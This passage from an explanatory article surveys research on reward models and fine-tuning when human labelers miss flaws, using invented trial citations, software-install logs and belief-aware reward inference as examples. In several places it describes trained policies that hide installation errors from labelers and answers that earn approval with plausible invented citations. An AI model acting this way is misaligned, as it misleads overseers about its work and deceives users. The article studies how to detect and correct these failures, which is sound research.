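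A student model can easily ignore random errors, but it can learn systematic ones, and "prefer the answer that cites a trial" is a very easy error to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model may imitate a weak model's errors if they are easy to learn, and adds that the weak model's misalignment can carry over too.

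Using several weak models as teachers might help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that learns how much weight to give each weak model while it trains the strong one. The method usually gave the most weight to the best weak model, although it had no information about which one that was. This can work against a hidden flaw only if at least one teacher catches it.

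The results for reward models are mixed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used six sets of comparisons, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each set, the researchers trained a small reward model on half of the original labels and had it relabel the other half. They then trained a reward model five to eight times larger on the new labels and tested it on unseen comparisons from the same set and from the other two sets on the same topic.

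One large model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. Le and colleagues also tried a training method from Burns and colleagues that encourages the student to make confident predictions so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. One student trained this way did well on its own dataset but was 0.39 points worse than its teacher on another.

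Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces the strong model's general knowledge with habits specific to one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representation of an answer drifts too far from the original language model's. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The method relies on the original model already representing the features that make an answer good, which for the magnesium question would have to include whether a trial exists.

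These experiments can't settle the objection, because they count the datasets' original labels as correct. If the original annotators missed invented citations, a student that also accepts them is scored as correct. The teacher's errors are also those of a small model, and nobody has checked whether they resemble a blind spot shared by human labelers.

### A test that could separate the explanations

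A developer could test the objection with answers whose flaws are known. The test should independently vary whether a cited trial exists and how suspicious it looks, using citations the reward model has not seen in training.

| Citation in the answer | If the reward model has learned that trials should exist | If it has learned what labelers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, in an absurd-sounding journal | Low score | Low score |
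| Invented, in a plausible journal | Low score | High score |
| Real, in an odd-sounding journal | High score | Low score |
| Real, in a well-known journal | High score | High score |

The two middle rows distinguish the explanations. The developer should repeat the test after each refresh, since a reward model that passes at first may fail after training on many labels that favor plausible inventions.

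No published study seems to have run such a test on a reward model trained by labelers with a known blind spot. The closest evidence is indirect. Chandna and colleagues took a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and gave it the full stories in the reading task, and the policy learned to answer more accurately. The reward model had evidently learned something about correctness that carried over to a new task. But nobody knows how often its labelers had missed errors of this kind, so the result doesn't show that a reward model can overcome its labelers' mistakes.

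### Correcting for what labelers believe

Other methods change how the developer interprets the labels. Lang and colleagues, who proved that standard training maximises how good the behaviour looks, also asked how much a developer could learn from the labels by knowing exactly what labelers believe.

Take the labelers who can't tell real trials from invented ones, believe that 80% are real and therefore value any cited trial at 1.2. A developer who knows about the 80% can treat the values of real and invented trials as two unknowns. If the plain answer is worth 0, the labels imply

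$$0.8\,g_{\text{real}} + 0.2\,g_{\text{invented}} = 1.2$$

The true values, 2 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do 1 and 2, which would mean that labelers prefer invented trials to real ones. More comparisons of the same kind give the same equation, so they can't rule out the second pair.

Lang and colleagues describe the general case in their Theorem 5.2. Let $G$ list the true value of everything that might happen. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ has a row for each thing labelers might observe and a column for each thing that might have happened, and its entries are the labelers' probabilities. The apparent values are then $\mathbf{B}G$. With unlimited comparisons and an exact model of how labelers choose, another list of values $\tilde{G}$ explains the labels equally well if and only if

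$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ is harmless because it raises every value equally. The *kernel*, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change in value that averages to zero under the labelers' beliefs. In the magnesium example, one such change adds 1 to the value of a real trial and subtracts 4 from that of an invented one, since $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$. The matrix $\Gamma$ sums the rewards for individual steps into a total value, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ is the set of totals it can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of $\ker \mathbf{B}$ and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the labels determine the true values up to the constant.

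The ambiguity can be resolved if labelers sometimes catch the flaw. Suppose they see a citation so absurd that they are certain it is invented, and their choices imply a value of −2 for it. If they dislike all invented citations equally, then $g_{\text{invented}}$ is −2 and the equation gives $g_{\text{real}} = 2$. The developer can now penalize plausible invented citations that no labeler has caught.

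This calculation does what the reward model was supposed to do by itself according to the objection, but only if the developer knows the labelers' beliefs and the reward model can recognise which trials are invented. If the developer has a record that shows which trials are invented, it may be simpler to show it to the labelers. Modeling their beliefs makes more sense when the record is too long or technical for them to use.

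### Four small tests of the idea

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on their two software examples, in which an agent installs CUDA or NumPy and the labeler sees only the log. They fitted a reward model to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated labeler whose beliefs they knew, then computed the best policy for that reward model.

| Task and chance of success | Labeler's belief when the log is silent | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
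|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Tries and hides errors | Tries and hides errors | Tries and logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Tries and logs errors | Stops without trying | Stops without trying |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

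Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, and belief-aware training found it in three. The theorem guaranteed success only for the NumPy cases, where the ambiguity disappears. For CUDA, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors. The labels are therefore consistent with any split of value between the two kinds of success, including one that heavily rewards the hiding instruction. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in the second CUDA case to luck.

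Real developers wouldn't know labelers' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. For example, if labelers believe that 90% of trials are real and the developer assumes 80%, the inferred value of a real trial is 2.5 instead of 2. With ambiguity, however, the method can yield values that lead to a worse policy than standard training would.

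The developer also can't infer the labelers' beliefs from the labels alone. Lang and colleagues cite 2018 work by Mindermann and Armstrong, which found that you can't infer both how people choose and what they value from their choices without further assumptions. The labelers' value of 1.2 could come from people who hate invented citations but think most citations are real, or from people who don't care whether the cited trials exist. The developer would have to ask the labelers what they believe, or measure it in some other way.

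### Modeling the features that labelers have in mind

People don't assign probabilities to everything that might have happened, so Lang and Forré propose a simpler account. In their model, a labeler thinks about a few features of an answer, such as whether a program contains a security hole. Each feature $\omega$ has a value $R(\omega)$ to the labeler. The true value of an answer and the labeler's rating of it are

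$$G = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\omega)\,R(\omega) \qquad G_{\text{rating}} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

where $\lambda(\omega)$ is how strongly the feature is present and $\epsilon(\omega)$ is how strongly the labeler believes it to be present. Labelers in this model make mistakes about the features but not about how much they care about them.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with code that an evaluator rates for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four programs and misses a security hole in one. Because the evaluator never believes a program has a security hole, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes them. A reward function can therefore add points for security holes and still fit the ratings perfectly.

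If the evaluator also rates a program in which they catch a security hole, the ratings contain enough information to work out the penalty for a hole. Suppose valid code earns 3 points and a security hole lowers the rating by 8. The evaluator gives 3 to the program whose hole they missed and −5 to the one whose hole they caught. A developer who knows which hole the evaluator missed can subtract the ratings, find the 8-point penalty, and correct the mistaken rating from 3 to −5. A developer who doesn't know that the evaluator missed a hole sees two programs with the same features and fits the average, −1. The reward model then penalizes a security hole by only 4 points, and by less if evaluators miss a larger share of holes.

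In practice, developers don't have a list of the features labelers think about. Lang and Forré prove that developers could use a substitute model instead, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the labelers' features allow. The substitute must also leave no ambiguity, which is harder for a richer model because it allows more explanations of the same ratings.

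Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a capable language model. The model's internal activity on an answer would supply the true features. To get the labelers' beliefs, the developer could instruct the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tune it to do so. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. An instruction may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. If the model is supposed to simulate a fooled labeler but still represents the trial as invented, the method will treat the labeler's approval as approval of invented trials.

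### Rewriting the examples instead of training on preferences

*Iterative label refinement* uses the labelers' choices to improve the written examples from which a model learns, and involves no reward model. Before training on preferences, developers usually fine-tune a language model on *demonstrations*, which are prompts with answers for it to imitate. When the demonstrations contain mistakes, the method improves them in rounds:

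1. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each.
2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it did not train on, so it can't just repeat memorised mistakes.
3. A labeler compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. If the labeler prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one. In the simulations, the researchers allowed at most 15% of the demonstrations to change per round and gave priority to the most confident choices.
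5. The developer trains a fresh model on the revised demonstrations.

In the simulations where this method did better than direct preference optimization (DPO), both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable. The comparisons were still necessary, because performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the labeler to compare them.

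They also ran a test with people. Online workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each and no looking things up. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest. Other workers then had 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model for two rounds, with 1,000 comparisons per method in each round. Iterative label refinement improved the model steadily. DPO improved it slowly when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was heavy, and quickly but briefly when the penalty was light.

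The time limit made the demonstrations worse but doesn't seem to have made people much worse at comparing answers. The researchers note that the results most resembled their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Someone who can't explain random forests in two minutes may still recognise the better of two explanations, so the experiment doesn't test labelers who prefer the flawed answer.

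The method assumes that labelers choose the better answer more than half the time, which isn't true when the flaw is hidden from them. Suppose 10% of demonstrations cite an invented trial, the model's new answers do so equally often, and labelers prefer the answer with the invented trial in 64% of pairs where only one answer has it. Ignoring the cap on replacements, the share of demonstrations with an invented trial rises to 12.5% after one round and about 19% after three. Invented trials still become more common, but much more slowly than in the earlier reinforcement learning example, where the rate rose from 10% to 66% in a single round.

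### Why losses built for random mistakes don't help

Some training methods allow for wrong labels. They typically assume that a fixed share of labels has been flipped at random. If that share is $\varepsilon$ and the true preference for an answer is $p$, the labels will favour it with probability

$$p_{\text{label}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{label}} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

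The correction undoes the effect of random flips, which pull every preference towards 50%. Suppose the developer assumes that one label in ten is flipped. Labelers who catch a fifth of invented trials favour them 64% of the time, and the correction raises this to 67.5%. The invented trial's score lead over the honest answer grows from 0.58 to 0.73. The correction treats some of the honest answer's wins as random flips, although those wins include the cases in which labelers caught the flaw.

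A more cautious approach is to train the model to be only 90% confident in each label. This moves the preference towards 50%, from 64% to 61.2%, and reduces the lead to 0.46, but the invented trial still scores higher. To reverse the preference, the developer would have to assume that labelers are wrong more often than right on these particular pairs, and would need gold labels to establish that.

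The paper that introduced iterative label refinement tested three variants of DPO in a simulation where a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. rDPO applies the correction for random flips, cDPO takes the more cautious approach, and IPO changes the loss to prevent extreme preferences. The table gives accuracy on school math problems.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
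|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

None of the variants stopped the decline, and rDPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest two reasons. The small model's errors are systematic, because it repeatedly fails on the same kinds of reasoning. The starting model had also already learned mistakes from its demonstrations, which a better loss for comparisons can't easily correct.

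### Finding bad labels with a few trusted ones

A small set of trusted labels can help a developer find errors in a much larger set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this by estimating how each label affects the reward model's performance on the trusted comparisons. For a training comparison $d$, they compute

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

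Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ describes how the loss on that comparison changes with the reward model's parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ does the same for the trusted set. $H$ is the matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. The result approximates how much the loss on the trusted set would change if $d$ had slightly more weight in training. A large positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons, so the label is worth rechecking.

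The exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate $H^{-1}$ and compress the record for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

They tested the method on 15,000 of the comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short and 171 in which it was helpful without being sycophantic. The method was better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o and several standard outlier-detection techniques.

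Min and colleagues also applied it to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabeled. How useful that is depends on how many errors they would have found in 100 random comparisons and on whether they shared the original labelers' blind spots.

A developer could correct a hidden flaw without finding every bad label. If labelers chose the answer with invented trials in 64 of 100 mixed pairs, deleting 29 of those 64 labels would leave the honest answers ahead by 36 to 35. Reversing just 15 would put them ahead by 51 to 49. This assumes the developer doesn't change any correct labels by mistake.

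But the trusted set must include examples of the flaw. To find labels that favour invented trials, the developer needs comparisons in which someone has looked up the citations and marked the response with the invented trial as worse. The reward model must also treat the trusted examples and the suspect ones as similar. If all the trusted examples involve absurd journals, the method may fail to find labels that favour plausible inventions. The trusted set therefore needs examples that labelers missed, such as those found in a gold-label audit.
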